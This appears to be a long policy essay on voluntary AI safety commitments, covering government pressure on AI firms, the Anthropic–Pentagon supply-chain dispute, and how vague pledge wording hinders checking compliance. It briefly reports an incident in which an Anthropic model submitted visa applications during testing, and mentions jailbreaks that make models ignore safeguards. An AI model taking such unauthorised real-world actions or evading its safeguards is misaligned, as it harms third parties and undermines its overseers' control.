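Companies responded in three ways to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. Most leading developers signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest, especially the part on copyright, as harmful to innovation.

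A company that doesn't sign may still sell in Europe, but has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the act. In its guidance, the European Commission suggests that such a company might compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. xAI is in this position for transparency and copyright, but can rely on the code for safety.

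Under the AI Act, the Commission could fine providers of these models from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, that would have been about $5 billion based on its 2024 revenue. However, a company can be fined only for breaking the law, not merely for refusing the code.

By the baseline test, this is pressure without coercion, because Meta could still choose how to comply, as it was entitled to. Only the extra requests for information are doubtful. They are reasonable if they replace information the Commission would have gained from the code. They would become coercive if officials sent Meta three times as many questions as they needed, to show other companies what happens if they refuse.

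Kaplan made a more serious complaint, that the code may go further than the act. If so, officials could use the burden of proving compliance separately to obtain promises that the legislature never required. Suppose signing the code costs a company 12 units, while complying directly with the act costs 8, plus 5 for extra paperwork. The company will sign, and 4 of its 12 units will go toward commitments the legislature never required. It could still refuse at a cost of 13, so it has a reasonable alternative. If the paperwork cost 50, it would be much harder to call the code voluntary.

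### Two American requests in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which the US government would test advanced AI models before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), agencies were to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered". The developer of a covered model could give federal evaluators access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, but it could also decline or release the model before the evaluators had finished. The government received no power to license or block a release.

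A developer that declines to participate under this order is no worse off than before, so the order itself doesn't coerce anyone. Tech Times suggests that participation could still become commercially important, because banks, hospitals and defence contractors may trust a model more if the government has tested it. That would be an offer rather than coercion, because a developer has no right to a customer's confidence and a bank that prefers a tested model is choosing sensibly.

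The baseline would change if agencies began to punish non-participants in unrelated business. This concern has some basis because the National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which had blacklisted Anthropic three months earlier. A developer invited to join by such a customer may wonder what would happen if it refused. The recipient's perception matters under the third *Vullo* factor, but general nervousness about the government would be weak evidence unless an official had linked joining to the unrelated business.

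In a second, less polite request in October 2026, the president's new AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the instruction to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested. The task force's leaders said that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated". Yet the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

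On the *Vullo* factors, the instruction is worded as a command and refers to consequences without naming them. The leaders also have considerable power between them. They include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary who wrote the memo justifying Anthropic's blacklisting and will now build the system through which companies report. No company has publicly described the instruction as a threat, but most would be reluctant to be the first to do so.

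It is less clear that a company is entitled to refuse what the instruction asks. If a developer's model files false applications with a government department, that department has a strong claim to be told quickly, and a narrow duty to tell the victim would be hard to call coercive. But "any instances of rogue behavior", in Gold's description, could also include an odd result in a closed laboratory test that did the government no harm. A statute would have to define which incidents must be reported and the penalty for not reporting them. The task force's warning defines neither, so some companies may report far more than anyone needs out of caution, and others may bet that the warning won't be enforced.

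### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Pressure can also push a company to abandon a commitment. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department wanted the company to remove both limits.

Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While the limits were in place, the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance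 law had not been written with AI in mind. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Hegseth said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department then applied the risk label under two separate laws.

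Both sides accept that the department could simply have stopped buying Claude. Anthropic's lawyer said so in court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The table therefore compares each measure with the natural baseline, a supplier losing a contract because it won't accept the customer's terms.

| Measure against Anthropic | What an ordinary rejected supplier faces | Legal position in late November 2026 |
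|---|---|---|
| The department stops buying Claude | The same | Not in dispute |
| Supply chain risk label under a provision dating from 2010 | No label | District court struck it down on 27 August |
| Supply chain risk label under a 2018 act | No label | Appeals court upheld it on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Ban on use by all federal agencies | Freedom to sell to other agencies | District court blocked it |
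| Ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Freedom to sell to contractors | District court blocked it |
| Compulsory supply under the Defense Production Act | Freedom to walk away | Hegseth threatened it but chose the risk label |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. The 2010 provision concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, and Lin found no sign that officials actually feared this. Hegseth had been ready to declare the company essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The department's own memo counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The ruling was a final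 judgment and vacated the label (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington took nearly the opposite view of the label under the 2018 act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that two of the three judges found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. In their view, the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, without regard to the company's opinions on regulation. They also found Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented over whether Anthropic fits the act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic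 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two courts also assessed the danger differently. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin attributed the refusals at one health agency to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model, and found that Anthropic couldn't monitor, alter or shut down the version it had supplied to the military. In Lin's account, the two disputed limits were only contract terms.

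In the government's defense, the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk, whether or not it intends sabotage. If that is right, the label accurately describes the product, and the company can't complain that it hurts sales. But the argument would apply to any supplier with conditions in its contract, and it can't justify making a firm that sells office software to an army contractor stop using Claude for its payroll.

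The breadth of the February ultimatum is the best evidence of coercion. Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic off from customers who had no connection with the disputed uses, which would have left it much worse off than a supplier the government had simply turned down. This evidence holds even if the courts uphold the label under the 2018 act. Whether the label alone was coercive is harder to judge, because that depends on whether officials honestly saw a risk, and two courts have disagreed about that.

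On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. For now, one label is void but the other is in force, and Anthropic puts its losses from the latter at billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

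Anthropic gave unusually strong evidence of integrity by keeping its limits despite those consequences. Whether a company should be able to set such limits is a separate question. Hegseth objected that a vendor was seeking a veto over military decisions, and the appeals court likewise held that balancing these risks belongs to the president and the secretary. Citizens can vote out a president but have no say in Anthropic's usage policy. The objection is a fair reason for the department to buy from another vendor, but it doesn't justify ruining Anthropic.

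The dispute also makes later pledges harder to interpret. Anthropic signed the White House accord on 29 September, four days after it lost in the appeals court. Nothing public suggests that anyone linked the two, and Amodei had been asking for more safety rules for years. But a company with a pending case against its government has an obvious reason to appear at the signing ceremony, and an observer can't tell how much that reason influenced its decision to sign.

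### Customers, investors and rivals

Private pressure is different because nobody owes a company their business. A hospital that buys only from developers with outside audits may cost a developer a lot of money, but it takes nothing the developer had a right to. The same is true of an investor who sells shares or a researcher who takes a job elsewhere.

American law gives considerable protection to customers who act together for political ends. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the peaceful parts of a boycott of white-owned shops by Black citizens in Mississippi. Competitors have less freedom to act together. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court found the agreement illegal even though the designers said they were fighting theft.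 Antitrust law thus sets its own baseline, under which a firm is entitled to have competing businesses decide separately whether to deal with it.

Pressure to join a joint AI pledge can become coercive because some large developers also sell computing power to smaller ones. A single cloud company that requires its customers to have a safety framework is setting terms of business, and a startup can try another provider. But if all the large cloud companies agreed to serve only signers of a pledge they had written themselves, the startup would have no reasonable alternative.

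A joint pledge can burden small rivals without any such boycott. Suppose the promised audit costs $2 million a year. A developer with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.01% of it on the audit, while a startup with revenue of $10 million spends 20%. If customers come to expect the audit, the startup must pay for it or lose them. Whether this is unfair depends mostly on what the audit is for. A startup whose model could help someone build a biological weapon should not be excused from a test because it is small. But if its model only sorts invoices, the audit protects only the larger company. The European code reduces the problem by applying its safety chapter only to makers of the most capable models.

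### The rise and fall of the net-zero alliances

Financial firms came under pressure first to join collective climate pledges and then to leave them. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with United Nations backing. Members promised to bring the emissions linked to their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, and to set interim targets. Campaigners, investors and governments were urging banks to act before that year's climate summit in Glasgow, and membership eventually passed 140. Insurers and asset managers formed similar groups.

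Republican officials in the United States argued that these alliances were illegal agreements among competitors to deprive fossil fuel companies of funding. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from six large American banks about their membership. In May 2023, 23 state attorneys general wrote to members of the insurers' alliance about possible antitrust violations. AXA, Allianz and Lloyd's left within weeks, and the alliance closed the following year.

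The legal theory has some force, because if competing insurers agree to stop covering coal mines, the mines lose the benefit of that competition. The alliances answered that each member set its own targets and decided separately whom to serve. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states brought a related claim against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three asset managers had used their shareholdings in coal companies to reduce output and raise prices. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in August 2025, finding the allegations plausible but not deciding whether they were true.

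The six largest American banks left the banking alliance between early December 2024 and early January 2025, after Donald Trump's election victory, and several large European banks followed in the summer of 2025. The remaining members voted to close the alliance in October 2025, although no court had found that it broke antitrust law.

An honest warning that a pledge may be illegal isn't coercive, since no bank is entitled to break antitrust law. But if officials used costly investigations to punish banks for their views on climate, they were doing roughly what Vullo allegedly did to insurers. The public record is consistent with both, and many officials probably had both motives. In either case, the threat of litigation was enough to make withdrawing worthwhile, because a bank could avoid years of legal expense by leaving a pledge that was doing less and less for its reputation.

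AI developers who agree on safety face some of the same antitrust risk. A promise by rivals to slow down directly restricts output, unlike a promise to publish test results. Officials can't give the signers immunity merely by hosting the signing. A group that wants a durable pledge to slow down would need a statutory exemption, or at least a clear statement from the enforcement agencies, before it signs.

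### Is the pressure worth it?

The main argument for keeping some pressure on firms is that they make few costly promises without it. Almost no firm will adopt an expensive measure that brings it nothing, however admirable the measure is. American manufacturers reduced toxic releases more where conservation groups were growing, and the banks' promises closely followed changes in the political climate.

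Opponents object first that officials pressure companies without due process. A regulator who wants to fine a company must name the offence, show evidence and allow an appeal, but an official who telephones the company need not do any of this. In Anthropic's case, the department withheld the documents behind its decision until the company sued. But officials can apply pressure openly by putting the request in writing, stating the consequences of refusal and giving the company time to answer. The government has a practical reason to give notice and a chance to respond, because the appeals court relied partly on both when it upheld the surviving label.

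The lack of a vote is harder to remedy. When officials use pressure to get what a legislature has declined to enact, they avoid the debate in which opponents might have improved or defeated the rule. Legislators' power to step in later is a weak safeguard, because a pledge can make them think the matter is settled. The European approach is better in this respect because the legislature imposed the duties before the code filled in the details. An American official who warned of a bill already before Congress would also be pointing to a decision that elected representatives will make.

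Pressure to join can also lead to resentful compliance. In a 2006 experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one person chose how much to give up to benefit another, who could either impose a minimum or trust them to decide. Most people gave less when a minimum was imposed, apparently because they disliked being distrusted. The participants were students, and companies may respond differently, since a firm's lawyers may carry out even an unwelcome promise conscientiously. But the staff who do the work can still resent it.

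Coercion matters more for some promises than for others. A company that resents being pressured to join can still publish a safety framework or report an incident on time, and outsiders will see whether it has. But if the promise is to search a new model for dangers that nobody has described yet, a team that just wants to satisfy an official will run only the tests on the list.

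## How the wording decides what can be checked

If a team runs only the tests on an official's list, an outsider can at least check that it ran them. Many AI pledges contain no such list. In 2023, for example, companies promised the White House that they would "work toward information sharing" with each other and with governments about risks. One phone call to a competitor might keep that promise, and a company that had shared nothing could still claim to be working toward it.

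For an outsider to check a promise, it needs to specify who must act, what they must do, by what date, and what evidence they will produce afterwards. It also needs a threshold, meaning the amount that counts as enough or the result that triggers the duty. The shutdown promise in the Paris declaration specifies who must act and what they must do, since developers have to build a fairly definite mechanism. But it sets no deadline, no standard for how quickly or reliably the mechanism must work, and no duty to show it to anyone.

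### Rewriting a promise to the White House

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments based on the principles of safety, security and trust. The companies promised to test their models with red teams, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and to share information about risks. They also promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies the weights has the model. The remaining promises were to mark AI-made audio and images, report publicly on what models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

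None of these promises has an end date. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

The promise about outsiders sounds fairly concrete but may leave room for large exclusions. Companies would set up "bounties systems, contests, or prizes" for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", much as software companies have long paid people who find security holes. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks. These are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and they are about the most obvious weakness an AI model can have. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the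 companies, told Transformer that a scheme with many such exclusions still "arguably complies".

A checkable version might read like this:

> By 1 January 2024, each signer will open a scheme that pays at least $5,000 to any outsider who shows it a new way to make its most capable public model give usable instructions for a chemical or biological weapon. The method must work in at least five tries out of ten. The signer will answer every report within 30 days. Every six months it will publish how many reports it received, how many it paid for, and how many of the methods still work.

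The figures are only illustrations, but under this wording a company that excludes jailbreaks has clearly broken its commitment, and a company with no scheme on 2 January has missed the deadline. A researcher who reports a working method and gets no reply for two months can also prove that the company broke its commitment.

The new wording makes a breach visible, but it has drawbacks. Somebody still has to decide whether instructions are "usable", preferably somebody who doesn't work for the signer. The promise is also much narrower than the original, since a jailbreak that helps someone attack a power station earns nothing. A company would need several such clauses to cover what the vague one seemed to cover. And a signer could meet every term while making the scheme so tedious that few people use it.

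Vague wording can also make it unclear which models a promise covers. The July 2023 commitments applied to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" meant July 2023, the promises would soon cover nearly every serious new model. If it meant the day of release, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to test anything. In September the White House changed the standard to the signer's own most advanced model, so staying behind the leader no longer exempts a company. However, a company can still release ten models slightly less powerful than its best one without the commitments applying to any of them.

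### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to check the 2023 promises. The White House had not defined what would count as keeping these promises, so the team first made them checkable by splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the original text. For example, the commitment on red teams became three questions: whether the company tests its models internally, whether outsiders test them, and whether the tests cover all the listed risks.

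With 16 companies, this produced 480 judgements. The researchers assessed each company's flagship model using only what the company had published by 31 December 2024. Two of them, working separately, scored every item, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had also had the least time. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

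| Commitment | Average score | A detail behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and got full marks anyway |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Study risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
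| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a consortium set up by a government body, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
| Test models with red teams | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk on the list |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
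| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The average score for model weights depends on how one counts Palantir, a data analysis company. The paper's text lists Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero, which gives an average of 17%. But one of the paper's tables gives Palantir full marks, which would leave ten zeros and raise the average to 23%. Either way, the average for model weights is the lowest of the eight.

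The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Both the July and September signers had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

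These two findings are almost the same, because six of the seven July signers are the six members of the Forum. The seventh is Inflection, which scored 37%, well below the average for the companies that signed in September. One company is weak evidence, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early matters by itself. Membership also earned some companies a point, because the Forum counted as a place to share information about risks. One point in 30 is about 3 percentage points, so this explains only a small part of the 34-percentage-point gap.

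### What the scores leave open

The study gives a company credit only for measures supported by adequate public evidence. A company that scores zero for protecting model weights may therefore protect them well but withhold the details to avoid helping attackers. Companies promised to publish such evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, so a low score on another commitment doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Still, at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on model weights with public documents, so the others could probably disclose more without making theft easier.

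Asking companies directly doesn't produce much better results. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signers in 2024, and six answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, outside reports of weaknesses and public reporting.

The study's scoring is also inconsistent for promises that don't apply to a company. A company that makes no images got all four points for marking images, which is worth 13 percentage points of its total score. A company that develops few or no models of its own, and so has few weights to steal, could get zero for protecting them. The researchers had to score both cases somehow because the White House had given every signer essentially the same list. As a result, a gap of 10 points between two companies with different businesses doesn't mean much.

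The indicators also inherit the vagueness of the original text. For example, companies "commit generally" to protecting children, without specifying how. The researchers gave Meta the point because it works with two child protection groups, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A stricter reader could have refused the point and still read the pledge correctly. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%, which is weaker agreement than it may seem because two people tossing coins would agree on about half of all yes-or-no questions.

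Some companies had already assessed their own compliance. Salesforce credited itself with encouraging outsiders to report problems because it runs a bug bounty programme, but it didn't specify that the programme covers its AI systems, so the researchers gave it no credit. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, while the researchers counted only information beyond what a company makes public. The commitments are worded so loosely that both the companies and the researchers can defend their readings.

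A company's score doesn't show that the pledge caused its conduct. OpenAI might have satisfied the same 25 indicators without signing. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but they may have done so because customers want that information before they buy. The study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed, so it can't measure the pledge's effect. It does show what signers disclosed publicly, which is valuable because the White House had created no way to check this.

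Wang and colleagues make three recommendations. First, each commitment should have a specific goal and make clear what evidence would show completion. Second, commitments should target particular companies, or a particular role in the supply chain, so that a company without models doesn't have to promise to protect them. A 2024 White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse did this by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties. Third, the public should be able to verify compliance. For instance, each signer could report after six months what it has done about each promise and, ideally, which of those actions it would not otherwise have taken.

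The third recommendation is the easiest to follow, and Anthropic has partly adopted it with a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. The page gives Anthropic's own view of its record, but a critic can now dispute a particular line in it. Companies would find it harder to report honestly on what they would have done without the pledge, because few will announce that a promise changed nothing.

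### Seoul: a document and a deadline

Ten months after the first White House signing, 16 companies in Seoul each agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. An outsider could quickly check whether a company had complied, because the commitment specified who would do what by when, and the published framework would be the evidence.

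The Seoul text, as released by the UK government, also specifies what a framework must contain. A company has to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples. It has to describe what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme case it must not develop or deploy the model at all. The text adds that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which is more than the White House had asked for.

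Other parts are worded much more loosely. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times, including in the passages about outside evaluations and about testing during training. Companies have to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks "if at all", so a company could comply by explaining that outsiders take no part. A company may keep developing a model only if risks stay below its thresholds, but the company itself sets the thresholds and assesses the risks.

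By December 2025, 20 companies had signed and 12 had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The 12 are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the frameworks of six signers as missing. These signers are 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, and their frameworks were still missing in early 2026. IBM and Samsung are partial cases. IBM summarised its existing AI governance but didn't publish a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices.

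The count changes if it also considers what the documents contain. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported days after the deadline that most of the original 16 had not met every component of the promise. It named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, although Meta has published a framework and xAI had put out a draft. Both counts can be right, because people can easily check that a document exists and still disagree about whether it is good enough.

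The text calls for thresholds and a readiness to stop. In METR's comparison of the 12 frameworks, nine have thresholds for dangerous abilities (all but Cohere's, Naver's and Nvidia's). Nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only Cohere's has neither kind of condition. All 12 have some arrangement for accountability and some procedure for updating the policy, which are easier to promise.

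Even with the definite wording of the Seoul commitment, only ten of the original 16 signers (63%) published a framework, and at least one of those was a draft. That is hardly better than the 53% average on the vaguer White House commitments, though the comparison is very rough because the two figures measure such different things. The Seoul wording did make failures easier to identify. Nobody can tell whether Mistral "works toward information sharing", but it is easy to check that the company promised a framework by February 2025 and missed the date by more than a year.

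### "Meaningful", "significant" and "may"

The frameworks are themselves pledges. They are usually much longer than the texts that called for them, but their wording has the same problem on a smaller scale. Companies mostly define their thresholds with imprecise words. In excerpts collected by METR, OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold was an ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, and Microsoft refers to "meaningful uplift". Suppose a trial finds that novices with the model complete 30% of the steps toward a weapon, and novices without it complete 20%. One company could call that meaningful and add safeguards, while another could call it modest and release the model, without either breaking its policy.

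Numerical thresholds help only if the company has to act on them. xAI relies on quantitative benchmarks more than most developers do, and its framework defines the harm it wants to prevent as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But the framework describes its thresholds and procedures as ones that "xAI may utilize", so the company could meet a threshold and do nothing without contradicting the framework.

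A number is also of little use to outsiders who can't see the data. One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improving AI is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is specific enough for an employee with access to the training records to apply, but an outsider would see only the dates on which OpenAI chose to release models.

Some thresholds depend on what competitors do. Meta's most serious level applies when a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta has described. If a rival has already released a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model arguably no longer does so uniquely, and the threshold changes even though its wording stays the same. This is defensible because holding back a model adds little safety when an equally dangerous one is available to everybody. But two companies with such clauses could each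 cite the other's model to justify releasing their own.

In 2025, risk management researchers graded all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is in charge. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving less credit for "we may" than for "we will". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers' own organisation had helped G42 write its framework, which may have affected its score.

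These scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. The graders also read only the frameworks, so a careful company scores badly if its document is thin, and a careless one may score well if its lawyers draft a good document. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would score 54%, three times the median, which is a better guide to what is achievable.

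The frameworks had very similar weaknesses in wording. Eight of the 12 had almost no numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities. None set a measurable limit on how often safeguards may fail, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreak attempts. None combined the severity of a harm with its probability to define how much risk the company would accept. The promises to pause were mostly discretionary, and the company's own leaders usually made the final decisions. Commitments to protect model weights tended to be more specific than commitments to protect against misuse, probably because computer security already has standards companies can cite by name.

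The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had since published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. It also found that these frameworks sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear account of who makes decisions. The index ranked Mistral, which had not published a framework by early 2026, last on safety overall.

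### Does loose wording have advantages?

Companies defend flexible wording by arguing that knowledge about AI changes quickly. In the framework excerpt given by METR, Microsoft justifies thresholds without numbers because they "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of risk assessment is still developing. This worry is reasonable, since a company that had tied its policy to one benchmark in 2023 might have found a year later that every model passed it, or that the benchmark didn't measure anything dangerous. A precise threshold in the wrong place can be worse than a vague one, because staff will focus on meeting the number and stop looking for other dangers.

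A company can still revise a commitment after wording it precisely. The Seoul text lets companies change their approaches if they publicly explain why, and all 12 frameworks already have a procedure for updates. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, the first from September 2023 and the latest numbered 3.4. A company that can revise its policy doesn't also need "may" in every paragraph to keep up with the science. Precise promises are more awkward to change because outsiders notice, and companies probably prefer loose wording partly to avoid that awkwardness.

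The worry that we know too little to set a threshold is strongest where nobody can yet measure the danger, as with the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. Any number would be mostly invented. But a company can still make a checkable promise about what it will do without knowing where the threshold should be. It could commit to running a described set of tests before each release, publishing the results within 30 days, and having a named executive sign the decision.

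The Seoul pledge offers little evidence of a large effect behind the other defence, that strict terms deter signers. All seven companies that accepted the looser White House commitments in July 2023 also signed in Seoul. Of the eight that joined the White House list in September 2023, only Cohere and IBM signed the Seoul pledge at the start, and Nvidia joined later. However, the Seoul text applies only to the most capable general-purpose models, which companies such as Adobe and Palantir don't obviously make. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI all signed just before the deadline for publishing a framework (MLex, 2025). The deadline evidently didn't deter them, though Magic had already published its framework in 2024. Nvidia has published one too, but the two Chinese companies had not done so by early 2026.

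This evidence is weaker than it looks, because missing the Seoul deadline carried no penalty, so companies had little reason to be deterred by strict wording. The European code of practice is a harder test because it is backed by law. Its safety rules require companies to define risk levels that "are measurable", which few had done voluntarily. Meta refused to sign the code, citing its legal uncertainty and reach, while xAI signed only the chapter that contains the measurable levels. Precise safety terms therefore seem to have deterred few companies, if any.

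Legal force may affect how companies word their commitments more than whether they sign them. A law that makes companies keep their promises but lets them choose all the wording gives them a reason to promise less. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a state lawyer can quote every "will" in the document against the developer. A cautious company will replace "will" with "may" wherever the statute allows. The European rule prevents this for risk levels by requiring them to be measurable.

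## Whether firms that sign behave better than firms that do not

A clearly worded promise lets outsiders check what a signer did, but not whether the signer would have done the same without signing. Researchers usually test this by comparing signers with similar firms that never signed. Economists have done this mostly for pollution, where good data exist. Since 1987 many American factories have had to report their toxic releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. This rule applies to factories both in and outside voluntary programmes, so researchers don't depend on what signers choose to disclose.

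### Why a plain comparison misleads

Comparing signers with non-signers after a pledge, or with their own past, reveals little about whether the pledge worked. Suppose that plants owned by signers each released 100 tonnes of pollution a year before a pledge and 80 afterwards, while other plants went from 60 to 45. Signers' plants still pollute far more than the others, perhaps because dirtier firms were keener to join. Their releases fell by 20 tonnes, but releases also fell at the other plants, so something other than the pledge was evidently reducing pollution.

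A difference-in-differences study compares the changes in the two groups. In this example, signers cut 5 tonnes more than non-signers, so the pledge seems to have helped a little. In percentages, however, signers cut 20% and non-signers cut 25%, so it seems to have done harm. Which result is right depends on whether signers would otherwise have matched the non-signers' cut in tonnes or in percentages. Data from earlier years can help answer that question but can't settle it. The method also overstates the pledge's effect if firms tend to sign just before making cuts they had already planned.

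Researchers can also match each signer with a non-signer of similar size, industry and past pollution. This accounts for differences they can observe, but not for others, such as how much a plant manager cares about the local river.

To deal with hidden differences between firms, economists look for an instrument, something that pushes a firm to sign but doesn't directly affect the conduct they are studying. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, use Dow Chemical as an example. If local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining an industry pledge becomes cheaper for Dow because it already has to do some of the work. Membership covers all of Dow's plants, including one in Louisiana, where the New Jersey politicians have no power. If plants like the Louisiana one turn out cleaner than similar plants whose owners felt no such pressure,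 the pledge is the likely cause. This reasoning fails if Dow learns a cleaner process in New Jersey and copies it in Louisiana, because the pressure then affects the Louisiana plant independently of the pledge.

### Responsible Care and pollution

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Its trade association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme's codes contain more than 100 management practices but no numerical targets. The pollution code requires "ongoing reduction" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 it had never expelled a member for failing to carry out the codes.

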